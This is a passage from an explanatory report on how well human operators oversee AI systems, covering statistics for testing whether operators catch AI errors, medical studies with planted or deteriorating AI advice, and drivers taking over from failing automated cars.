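c = ln[(1 − e) / (e × w)] / d′

If missing an AI error and overriding a correct output are equally bad, the operators in the example should raise their threshold to 1.64. They would get about 956 cases right but catch only 23 per cent of the AI's errors. If missing an error is ten times as bad, they should lower the threshold to 0.36. They would catch 71 per cent of the errors but get only 886 cases right, because they would also override about 10 per cent of the correct outputs. A hospital that rewards average accuracy may therefore push its radiologists to set their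 threshold too high.

Average accuracy can also stay the same while the threshold changes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, asked 290 people whether a theme was present in sets of 16 words. Some had a simulated AI that was right 70 per cent of the time. Those who saw its recommendations needed less evidence than people without AI to say that a theme was present, but overall accuracy did not differ significantly. People who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity, but their thresholds were no different.

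Thresholds from different studies are not directly comparable, because researchers define the signal differently. Benk and Miller's signal was a theme in the words. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) treats correct AI advice as the signal, so a negative c means a readiness to accept the AI's answer. In Chen and colleagues' study, a negative c means a readiness to reject the AI's answer.

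Berger and colleagues analysed 41,809 decisions from ten datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. People who initially disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time when it was right and 20 per cent of the time when it was wrong. Those averages imply a d′ of about 0.4. This figure covers only cases of disagreement, so it is not comparable with the 1.80 in the example, but it suggests that people are poor at judging whether they or the AI are wrong.

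The formulas fail if a rate is exactly 0 or 100 per cent, because z is then infinite. The usual correction adds 0.5 to the number of catches or false overrides and 1 to the number of cases. Testers also need to know which outputs are errors. When the possible error is unfairness, this can depend on the standard of fairness used, and Langer and colleagues point out that testers must choose that standard first.

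### Noticing that the whole system has deteriorated

An operator can reject a wrong output without realising that the AI has become unreliable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, in which someone such as a radiologist corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone such as a developer watches for changes over many cases.

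A single operator may see too few cases to notice a change in the AI's error rate. Suppose the rate triples from 5 to 15 per cent, and the operator still catches 40 per cent of the errors and falsely overrides 2 per cent of the correct outputs. The share of outputs she overrides rises from 3.9 to 7.7 per cent. In a day of 50 cases, overrides would rise from about two to about four, which could easily be chance. Over 1,000 cases from the whole department, they would rise from about 39 to 77, which is very unlikely to be chance. But this method fails if operators miss all the new errors, because the number of overrides will not rise.

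Detection and response need separate scores. Testers can give some operators an AI that deteriorates at a known point and others an AI that does not. They can then count how many cases pass before operators in the first group report a problem, and how many operators in the second group report a problem that does not exist. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with heart sounds in which only 12.5 per cent of physicians reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

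### How many operators a test needs

Each operator can meet the first unexpected failure only once, so a test of that moment yields one result per person. If each operator has a probability p of missing the failure, the probability that all n operators catch it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest miss rate that is still compatible with a perfect result, at 95 per cent confidence:

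p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 operators, p is 9.5 per cent, so even if all 30 catch the failure, operators in general might miss it almost one time in ten. The *rule of three* approximates p as 3/n. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug companies use it to put an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial experienced.

Testers can also start from the miss rate they want to rule out. Quality Digest gives the formula that manufacturers use to decide how many items to test:

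n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where C is the confidence and R is the reliability to demonstrate. To show with 95 per cent confidence that operators catch a failure at least 99 per cent of the time, testers need 299 operators and no misses. If one operator misses it, they need 473. Few hospitals have that many radiologists, so a claim that operators almost never miss a failure will usually go beyond the evidence.

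Small tests are much better at exposing a serious problem than at ruling one out. If 15 of 30 operators miss the failure, the true miss rate is almost certainly above 30 per cent. That is enough to judge the arrangement unsafe without testing more operators.

The result also applies only to the failure that operators saw. If testers divide 300 operators equally among ten failures, only 30 see each one. Even if all 30 catch and correct a failure, the upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still 9.5 per cent.

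Testing 30 operators on ten errors each does not give 300 independent trials, because one person's results all depend on that person's skill, habits and mood, and catching one error makes the next easier to catch. If 5 per cent of operators never check the AI and the rest catch every error, the true miss rate is 5 per cent, but a sample of 30 has a 21 per cent chance (0.95³⁰) of including only operators who catch every error. The testers would then see 300 catches in 300 trials and, if they treated the trials as independent, wrongly conclude that the miss rate was below 1 per cent.

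A common adjustment divides the number of trials by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of trials per person and ρ is the correlation between one person's trials. If ρ is 0.3, the 300 trials are worth about 81 independent ones, and a perfect result puts the limit at 3.6 per cent. When nobody misses anything, the data cannot show what ρ is, so testers have to estimate it from other studies or report a range.

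Trials that share a case are not independent either. Chen and colleagues put each question to each model three times and analysed the results by case, because otherwise the repeats would have counted as independent evidence. In the bleeding study, clinicians made 852 decisions about wrong AI outputs, but the study had only 30 videos and the AI was wrong on about one in six. Those decisions therefore probably concern about five videos, and a different five might have given a quite different catch rate.

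### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that oversight could count as successful if the operator and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person working unaided. Comparing them with the AI alone shows whether the operator adds anything, which matters when the AI could do the job without one. When people already do the job and the question is whether to give them the AI, the relevant comparison is with the unaided person.

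An operator can meet the unaided standard without checking the AI's outputs. In the example, someone who accepted every output would get 950 cases right, against 840 for operators alone. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* notes that many published experiments met this standard mainly because the AI was more accurate than the participants. An operator who accepts every output can't beat the AI, so comparison with the AI is the better test of whether operators correct errors.

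Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and combine results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the studies that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by an average of 0.35 standard deviations. An earlier meta-analysis by the same researchers, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. Results varied widely between studies, so neither average predicts how a particular pair will do.

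The design of the experiments may explain part of the shortfall. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 studies in the earlier meta-analysis and found that most gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was wrong. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in studies that told participants the right answers, though the evidence is tentative.

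Neither standard includes the operators' time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. People had to review 39.2 per cent of one system's work and 29.6 per cent of the other's for both to reach 76 per cent reliability.

The pair in the example meets both standards on average, although it beats the AI by only one case, which could easily be chance. On the 50 cases the AI gets wrong, the pair does far worse than the unaided operators. With the AI, operators get 22 fewer of those 50 cases right, but 133 more of the others. They would do better without the AI if a mistake on one of the 50 does more than about six times as much harm as a mistake elsewhere.

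Operators' accuracy with the AI also depends on how often the AI errs. If their catch rate and false override rate stay the same, their accuracy falls below 84 per cent once the AI is wrong on more than 24 per cent of cases. An AI that errs on 5 per cent of cases in the conditions it was built for could easily err on more than 24 per cent outside them.

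## What happens when people receive wrong AI advice

Operators may catch a different share of AI errors outside the conditions a system was built for, so testers can't rely on the catch rate from ordinary cases to calculate how well the operator and AI would do together there. The rate could rise if an AI far from its training data makes mistakes that look absurd to a person. But it could fall if the unusual case is also hard for the operator, because an operator who doubts her own answer has more reason to accept the AI's.

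### Are errors outside the boundary easier to spot?

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) expected people to do relatively better on out-of-distribution cases. Earlier experiments had typically split one dataset at random, trained the AI on part of it and tested people on the rest, so the test cases were similar to the training cases. Liu and colleagues instead excluded one kind of case from the training data.

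Online workers each did one of three tasks. Some read seven facts about a defendant, such as age and previous arrests, and predicted whether the defendant would break the terms of release before trial. Others predicted from similar facts whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The AI for these two tasks was trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, depending on the task, and the test included younger ones. The remaining workers guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Their AI was trained only on biographies of at least 281 characters, and the test included shorter ones.

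Each task had 1,296 participants, divided equally among six conditions with different amounts of AI help. Each participant judged ten cases like the AI's training data and ten unlike it. The table gives the accuracy of the AI and of the participants who had no AI help.

| Task | People, cases like the training data | AI, same cases | People, cases unlike the training data | AI, same cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
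| Breaking release terms | 60.9% | 68.4% | 55.9% | 55.0% |
| Reoffending | 60.0% | 65.5% | 54.5% | 56.1% |
| Profession | 63.5% | 84.1% | 68.4% | 76.6% |

The AI was less accurate on the unfamiliar cases in every task, and its predictions about young defendants were little better than chance. On familiar cases, people helped by the AI did worse than the AI alone. On unfamiliar cases they came closer to the AI's accuracy, but never beat it by a statistically significant margin. Liu and colleagues point out that the gap could narrow because the AI gets worse, even if people don't change their behavior.

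In the release task, participants' answers matched the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones, in all six conditions. Because there were only two possible answers, this means participants were more often right about the cases the AI got wrong when the defendant was young. This was true even in the three conditions that showed no AI prediction during the test, so the result does not by itself show that participants were noticing the AI's mistakes.

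The two kinds of error probably had different causes. When a model has been trained on thousands of similar defendants, many of its remaining errors will involve people who acted differently than their records suggested, such as a man who had missed court dates before but turned up this time. Nobody could predict that from seven facts about him. More of the errors about young defendants may have come from a rule that did not fit them, and a person who did not use that rule could avoid those errors.

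Comparing people who saw the advice with people who did not, on the same kind of case, better isolates its effect. On unfamiliar biographies, participants who saw the AI's answer made the same errors as the AI significantly more often than those who did not. The pattern was much the same for young defendants in the release task. Wrong advice therefore still misled people outside the conditions the system was built for. Letting participants edit a defendant's details to see how the prediction changed did not reduce their agreement with the AI's errors.

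People also disagreed with the AI for poor reasons. In a pilot with 15 students, some rejected its predictions when the explanation seemed counterintuitive. The AI had learned that defendants accused of violent offences were less likely to break their release terms, but one participant expected the opposite. Liu and colleagues suggest that such defendants may behave carefully because the consequences of breaking the terms would be so serious. Doubts like this participant's can lead people to override correct predictions.

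By contrast, participants in Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) relied on the AI more for out-of-distribution cases, where it was less accurate, according to *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). The results may differ because unfamiliar cases can also make people less sure of themselves. In the profession task, participants agreed with the AI slightly more on unfamiliar cases, and Liu and colleagues suggest that short biographies left them too unsure to trust their own judgement. Unaided participants were more accurate on the short biographies, so any loss of confidence was a poor guide to their ability.

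The answer also depends on what researchers measure. In this invented example, the same operators judge only cases the AI gets wrong.

| Share of the AI's errors that operators get right | Inside the boundary | Outside the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI's advice | 60% | 80% |
| With the AI's advice | 45% | 50% |

Operators with the AI catch slightly more of its errors outside the boundary than inside it, which suggests that those errors are easier to spot. But wrong advice lowers their success rate from the unaided baseline by 30 percentage points outside the boundary and only 15 inside it, which suggests that people rely on the AI too much in unfamiliar conditions. Both conclusions are right, but a test without the unaided baseline cannot show the larger loss.

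Liu and colleagues used a simple linear model that relied on which words appeared when it assessed biographies. A current language model would probably handle short biographies well, so different cases would fall outside the range it handles well. The 2021 figures are therefore a poor guide to how often people would catch errors made by today's systems, although the distinction between an easy case and persuasive advice still applies.

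### Adjusting for unusual cases

Operators who correct an AI's numerical forecast have to decide whether to change it and by how much. In *Warnings and Endorsements*, DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues tested whether people make larger corrections to predictions about outliers, meaning cases unlike the training data. They expected people's corrections for outliers and ordinary cases to be too similar in size.

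In one online experiment, some participants saw a mixture of outliers and ordinary cases, while others saw only one kind. The predictions of those who saw the mixture were 143 to 176 per cent further from the best possible prediction than those of the other participants. Suppose an AI's sales forecasts are 2 units too low for ordinary products and 20 units too low for unusual ones. Someone who sees only one kind of product can learn the right correction, but someone who sees both and adds 11 units every time will be wrong by 9 units on every product.

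Operators become more alert when a test of them working with the AI contains many errors. If many of the test cases fall outside the conditions the system was built for, operators may also learn a correction that suits those cases. They would be less prepared for a single such case in an ordinary week.

### Planted errors in medical cases

Several experiments have given clinicians wrong advice on realistic cases. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to judge whether patients with acute respiratory failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73 per cent of the time. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased version rated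 pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was at least 80. Showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the biased model made no significant difference.

The harm from the biased model was about four times the benefit from the standard one. Clinicians would therefore do worse with an AI than without it if it behaved like the biased model for more than about 20 per cent of patients and like the standard model for the rest. A hospital with many elderly patients could easily exceed that share, even if the AI had done well in a trial with younger ones.

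Training people to use AI may not prevent this kind of harm. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 physicians in Pakistan to two groups. All had taken a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The physicians worked through six written cases with advice from a language model, and the researchers planted errors in one group's advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 per cent for the group given accurate advice.

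The 11.6-point gap is an average over all six cases. If the planted errors affected scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about 23 points. The comparison group had good AI advice, so the gap combines the harm from wrong advice with the loss of correct advice. The trial cannot show whether the physicians would have done better with no AI, whereas Jabbour and colleagues measured that directly.

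### The heart-sound experiment

An operator who misses an occasional error might still notice if an AI started to fail most of the time. Schlicker and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in November 2026. Forty-eight participants listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, with a visual display of each, and classified them as normal or abnormal. The instructions gave the AI's accuracy as 96 per cent, but it was right on 90 per cent of the first ten sounds, 60 per cent of the second ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten.

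Half the participants saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The others classified each sound first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Answering first is a *cognitive forcing* technique, which makes people think before they can rely on the AI. Schlicker and colleagues expected it to help.

Participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81 per cent in the first block of ten to 58 per cent in the last. Those who judged first did not become significantly less accurate in their unaided answers, so tiredness and harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. The AI got every answer wrong in the last block, so participants corrected 58 per cent of its errors there, compared with about half if they had tossed a coin.

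Judging before seeing the AI's answer did not help overall. In the last block, participants who judged first scored 52 per cent, while those who saw the AI's answer first scored 65 per cent. The first group's own answers were about as accurate as at the start, but participants gave up some of the correct ones when the AI disagreed.

Most participants did not notice that the AI had deteriorated. When Schlicker and colleagues invited comments afterwards, six of the 48 (12.5 per cent) mentioned a decline in reliability. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 (37.5 per cent) said it had become less reliable. The figure was no higher among those who had judged each sound first (eight of 24) than in the other group (ten of 24).

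A calculation shows how someone can miss such a large decline. Suppose a physician gets 80 per cent of the sounds right on her own. If her errors are independent of the AI's, she will disagree with it on two or three of the first ten sounds, five in the third block and eight in the last. If the AI were 96 per cent accurate, she would disagree with it on at least eight sounds in only about one block in 5,000, so the last block gives her very strong evidence that something has changed.

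If a doctor considers one disagreement at a time and believes the AI's advertised accuracy, she has the same good reason to defer as any doctor who knows only the averages, because she would expect the AI to be right in about 86 per cent of their disagreements. She has to keep count of the disagreements to discover that the AI has failed.

Participants' average confidence in their own answers fell from 3.39 to 3.04 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the AI fell from 3.40 to 3.03. The drop in confidence was significant by the third block, but the drop in trust was not significant until the fourth. Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answers became less confident even in those initial answers, although their accuracy had not fallen. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to question themselves instead of the AI.

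The paper calls all the participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were residents still working under supervision and only 11 were experienced doctors. Eight of the participants had used digital recordings of this kind before. The study found no effect of experience, but with so few experienced doctors it could easily have missed a moderate one. The participants also worked in a quiet room without a patient to examine or other test results to consult. That extra information might have helped them, but the interruptions of a clinic might have made their performance worse.

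The failure was unusual because the researchers edited the AI's answers by hand and made its performance decline much faster than in most real failures. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had malfunctioned. The people who judged each sound before seeing the advice got the same mismatched material, and their unaided accuracy held up, so the mismatch alone did not make the sounds much harder to classify. It may still have affected how people responded to the AI, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of ten wrong answers in a row.

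An accuracy of zero is also odd in a yes-or-no task. Half the sounds in each block were abnormal, so an AI that guessed or called everything normal would be right about half the time. To be wrong every time, it would have to separate the two kinds of sound perfectly and then swap the labels. A software fault could cause this, but an unfamiliar stethoscope or patient group would more likely produce something like the third block, in which the AI was right half the time.

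### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

The participants in the heart-sound experiment never found out which answers were right. Doctors sometimes see what happens to their patients, which ought to reveal a faulty AI eventually. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with physicians recruited online. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

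The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70 per cent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 per cent without it, whatever their label. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated how effective the drug was for each group, from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug as the correct rating.

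| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In both experiments, physicians believed the labels despite the outcomes they saw. In the first, many patients labeled "less sensitive" did not get a drug that would have helped them as much as it helped other patients. Physicians' general attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how often they gave the drug, and neither did how reliable they thought this system was.

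Following the AI also distorted the evidence. With the working drug, the average physician treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 65 per cent of them recovered, compared with 48 per cent of the others. A physician who compared only these recovery rates would think the AI's labels were correct. To discover the mistake, she would have to compare the two groups among treated patients only, or among untreated patients only. But a physician who treats 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" group leaves only about three patients in it untreated.

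That explanation does not work for the useless drug, because both groups recovered equally often. The average physician treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left 19 untreated, and around 70 per cent of each recovered. Anyone who kept count had a reasonable test of the drug, yet the physicians still gave it an average rating of 47 for that group. The AI's labels account for the 20-point difference between the groups, but not for the whole mistake, because people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered anyway.

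Vinas and colleagues deliberately removed everything else a doctor would normally know, such as the patient's history, and did not say whether anyone had validated the AI. The physicians may reasonably have assumed that it worked, and they had no protocol for checking it. A hospital could check it by tabulating recoveries by label and by treatment, which is more reliable than doctors' memories of their own patients.

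### How much operators do correct

Operators in these studies rejected some of the wrong advice. Even after several blocks of poor advice, participants in the heart-sound experiment corrected more than half of the AI's errors. In the last three blocks, they did better with the AI than it would have done alone. The physicians treating imaginary patients gave the working drug to more than half of those the AI had labelled less sensitive. Clinicians using Jabbour and colleagues' biased model were still correct about 62 per cent of the time.

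People can outperform a failing AI and still do worse than they would without it. In the heart-sound experiment, when the AI's accuracy was 60, 50 or 0 per cent, participants using it did better than the AI alone but worse than participants working unaided. In the first block, when the AI was right nine times out of ten, the same participants scored 81 per cent, so they would have done better to accept every answer. The nurse study at Ohio State found a similar danger when the AI's predictions were misleading.

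If the AI's accuracy has dropped to 60 per cent, it is better to switch it off and let people work alone. But someone has to notice the drop first, and few participants did, so a hospital that plans to fall back on unaided doctors needs another way to detect it.

An AI may also remain useful outside the conditions it was built for. On the unfamiliar biographies, it was still more accurate than unaided people, and people who saw its answers generally did better than those who did not. A rule to ignore the AI on every unfamiliar case would have made operators less accurate. For young defendants, where the AI's accuracy was close to chance, its help made no significant difference to people's accuracy.

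People can sometimes adjust when they know which cases are unusual. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues found that a warning on outliers brought participants 35 per cent closer to the best possible prediction. This suggests participants had struggled partly because they could not tell which cases needed a large correction. But operators would get no such warning in a blind spot.

### Wrong advice and unfamiliar conditions

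Most of the medical experiments used wrong AI advice about ordinary cases. The studies differ in where the errors came from and who had to catch them.

| Study | Source of the errors | Cases unlike the training data? | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | The model's own mistakes | Yes: younger defendants or shorter biographies | Online workers |
| DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues | Predictions for outliers | Yes | Online participants |
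| Jabbour and colleagues | Systematically biased predictions | Not tested | Hospital clinicians |
| Qazi and colleagues | Errors planted in the advice | Not tested | Physicians |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Answers edited by hand | No, apart from mismatched pictures in the last block | Medical students and physicians |
| Vinas and colleagues | Meaningless labels | Not tested | Physicians |

The clinicians in these studies faced wrong advice, but the people who faced unfamiliar conditions were mostly not experts in the task, so the studies don't show how well an experienced doctor corrects an AI when a patient differs from those it was trained on. The doctor may recognise that the patient is unusual, which a crowd worker given seven facts about a defendant could not easily do, but she may also have seen few such patients herself.

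The planted-error results probably carry over best to blind spots that look ordinary. For example, if a scanner's new software subtly changes the images, the doctor sees a familiar kind of scan and answer, much as she would in an experiment with edited advice. The results are a weaker guide when the change is obvious, such as when a system built for children's hearts receives a recording from a 70-year-old. Doctors might become suspicious, or they might assume the developers had allowed for it.

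The heart-sound experiment came close to testing this. The researchers told participants that the AI had been trained on data from patients aged 21 or younger, but controlled its errors by block, not by the patient's age. Testers could run a real heart-sound AI on recordings from children and older adults and use its mistakes in a joint test, with an unaided group for comparison. If doctors caught a smaller share of the AI's errors on older adults, comparing them with the unaided group would show whether those recordings were harder to judge or the AI's advice had done more harm.

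## Taking over in time from a failing system

When an AI is already acting, an operator who notices an error too late may do no better than one who never notices. Testers therefore have to measure whether operators correct the AI's errors before a deadline.

### The time budget

The deadline is the last moment when the operator's action will still work. The *time budget* is the time between the first visible cue and the deadline, during which the operator has to notice the problem, decide what to do and act.

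Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle that its system has not detected. The driver can recognise the obstacle from 150 m away, and takes 3.5 seconds to notice it, decide to stop and press the brake. The car covers 105 m in that time, which leaves 45 m. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs

30² / (2 × 8) = 56 m

to stop, so it hits the obstacle. Half a second less would have been enough, because the driver would have had 60 m.

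More generally, a driver who can recognise an obstacle at distance d, in a car with speed v and deceleration a, has to start braking within

d/v − v/(2a)

seconds. The result is very sensitive to the conditions.

| Conditions | Time to notice, decide and brake |
|---|---|
| As in the example | 3.1 s |
| Wet road (deceleration of 5 m/s²) | 2.0 s |
| Fog (obstacle recognisable at 100 m) | 1.5 s |
| Wet road and fog | 0.3 s |
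| Wet road and fog, at 20 m/s | 3.0 s |

Weather that takes a system outside its boundary conditions can also leave the driver less time to take over. In a wet fog at full speed, no driver, however alert, could take over in time. Slowing down gives the driver more time, which is one reason to give a system a safe state to fall back to.

Late action can still help. The driver in the example hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s instead of 30, which could save the people in the car, though a pedestrian might still die. An operator who tries to stop a missile after it has left the launcher may achieve nothing. Testers should decide before the test which late responses count as useful.

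A time budget longer than the average response time can still be too short for many operators. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on drivers taking over control of a car after a takeover request. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the mean time to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72. That average is within the 3.1 seconds of the example, but takeover times usually have a long tail of slow drivers. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, a common shape for such data, with a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation half as large, about 30 per cent of drivers will take longer than 3.1 seconds.

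### Seeing the hazard and not acting

In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 106 Volvo employees supervise a highly reliable automated car as it followed another car on a test track at up to 70 km/h. After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved to reveal a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car in the lane. The automated car braked by itself for 30 of the drivers, only one of whom started steering before it braked. It did not brake or give a warning for the other 76, and 21 of them (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

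These 76 drivers had instructions explaining that the system had limits and that they were responsible for intervening. Sixty of them also had classroom training, which mentioned objects in the lane as an example. If they looked away too much, they got a reminder. Half of the 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. Nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who could take their hands off.

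Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, used video of the same 76 drivers to work out when each one reacted. The object first came into view about 11 seconds ahead, then was hidden by the leading car until it was about 3 seconds (60 m) away. Drivers who waited for the second view had about 1.9 seconds to start braking at 8 m/s², while those who began planning at the first view had more than 9 seconds. Most of those who avoided the object steered around it without braking. If the next lane is free, a driver can start steering later than they would need to start braking and still avoid the object.

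Drivers who trusted the car to handle the situation and drivers who did not showed surprise at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object. But the trusting drivers typically started to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for the others, so much of their delay came after they had noticed something. Of the 46 drivers with high trust, 21 crashed, and about half of those never steered. None of the 26 drivers with low trust crashed. One driver who hit the object had been about to steer, but expected the car to avoid it.

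Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that drivers who expect the car to act let an obstacle loom larger before they respond. But the drivers rated their trust after the event, so the crash may have influenced their answers.

The experiment may overstate how many drivers would crash on a public road, since some of those who hit the bag remarked that it was a controlled test and probably not dangerous. It may also understate the number, since half an hour is little time to build up trust compared with a year of commuting. With only 76 drivers, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 19 to 39 per cent, rather than the 28 per cent observed. The result still casts doubt on the common safeguard of monitoring drivers' eyes and hands, because a system that checked only those would have classed many of these drivers as ready to intervene.

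### Failures with and without an alarm

A car that detects its own limits can alert the driver to take over. McDonald, Sarkar and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such an alert in *Modeling driver behavior during automated vehicle platooning failures*. They put 64 people with no experience of automated cars in a simulator. Some got an alert when the automation failed and others got none. They had to respond to an obstacle or to a vehicle that braked unexpectedly, in more and less urgent versions.

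When the system failed without an alert, drivers took over only slightly later on average, but they came closer to colliding and manoeuvred more violently. The effect depended on how urgent the situation was. A tester who compared only average takeover times could have concluded that the alert hardly mattered.

Counting detections can hide the same problem. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Louw and others on silent failures of automated steering. Every driver eventually responded to every failure, but those with a second visual task took longer and left their lane more often.

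Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, made a simulated car drift off course on a bend, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly, to vary how long drivers had to respond. They asked 20 people to keep the car on the road, and drivers left it in only 0.25 per cent of trials. When a failure gave them an extra second, they took about 0.64 seconds longer to respond, so only about a third of the extra time remained as a safety margin. Testers therefore cannot measure reaction time in one situation and assume it will be the same in a more or less urgent one. Responses varied more within each person than between people, so a driver who reacts in time once may not do so again.

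These drivers had unusually good conditions. The steering failed in every trial, each person did 192 trials, and there was no traffic. Mole and colleagues used the results to predict what would happen if the steering failed two seconds before the car crossed the edge of the lane. Their model predicted that 1.3 per cent of drivers would leave the lane, or 4.4 per cent if they were also doing a listening task. They then added one second to the takeover time, because other research suggests that unexpected takeovers take about that much longer. With this delay, the model predicted that the car would leave its lane in more than 75 per cent of failures on typical rural and motorway bends. That figure is an extrapolation, but it shows that an almost perfect result from prepared drivers is a poor guide to how surprised drivers would perform.

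An alarm can also come too late to help. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two real vehicles in situations at the limits of their steering systems. One vehicle's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before it left the lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* (2023), a simulator study, puts the upper limit of drivers' steering reaction time at 1.74 seconds. A driver who relied on either vehicle's alarm would usually be out of the lane before responding. Testers should treat such failures as silent, even though the system gave a warning.

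Even without an alarm, drivers can respond better to a failure if they know what to look for. DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 drivers to identify situations in which the automation would predictably fail. The drivers changed where they looked as such a failure approached, and took over sooner than when the failure was unpredictable. However, such training cannot prepare drivers for failures that nobody has anticipated.

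In Wang and colleagues' own experiment, 48 drivers each faced six silent failures in a moving simulator. Some hazards were in plain view, such as roadworks, while others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. The hazard, or an indirect clue to it, appeared 8 to 15 seconds ahead. Drivers did not take over in about 15 per cent of the 218 events analysed. They took over less often at night and when the hazard was hidden. When they did take over, they had about 0.6 seconds less left at night and about 1.1 seconds less for hidden hazards.

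Some of the other 85 per cent may not have been safe. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or steered, so any takeover before the collision counted as a success. The time left at takeover averaged only 1.1 seconds. At 50 km/h, a driver braking at 8 m/s² has to start about 0.9 seconds before impact to stop in time, so some of these successes would probably have been crashes. The drivers had also practised on a silent failure, and three-quarters of them had an experimental display showing what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both.

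Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* describes a simulator experiment in which drivers using automation recognised hazards more slowly than when they drove by hand, yet overestimated their readiness to respond.

### What accidents add

Accidents provide evidence about how operators behave when the consequences are real and they are not in a test. Investigators can often find out what used up the time available for taking over. They cannot work out how often operators catch errors, because they rarely learn about the times when an operator stepped in and no accident followed.

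On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that its software did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the system kept reclassifying her and never predicted her path correctly. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had built in a one-second delay to avoid braking for false alarms. The operator got an audible alert 0.2 seconds before impact.

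The cue available to the operator was the sight of the woman. The car was doing about 44 mph, so the operator had to brake hard by about 1.2 seconds before impact to stop it in time. If the operator could have seen her when the radar first detected her, there were more than four seconds to notice, decide and brake. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. This operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about one second before impact, too late to stop the car even by braking instantly.

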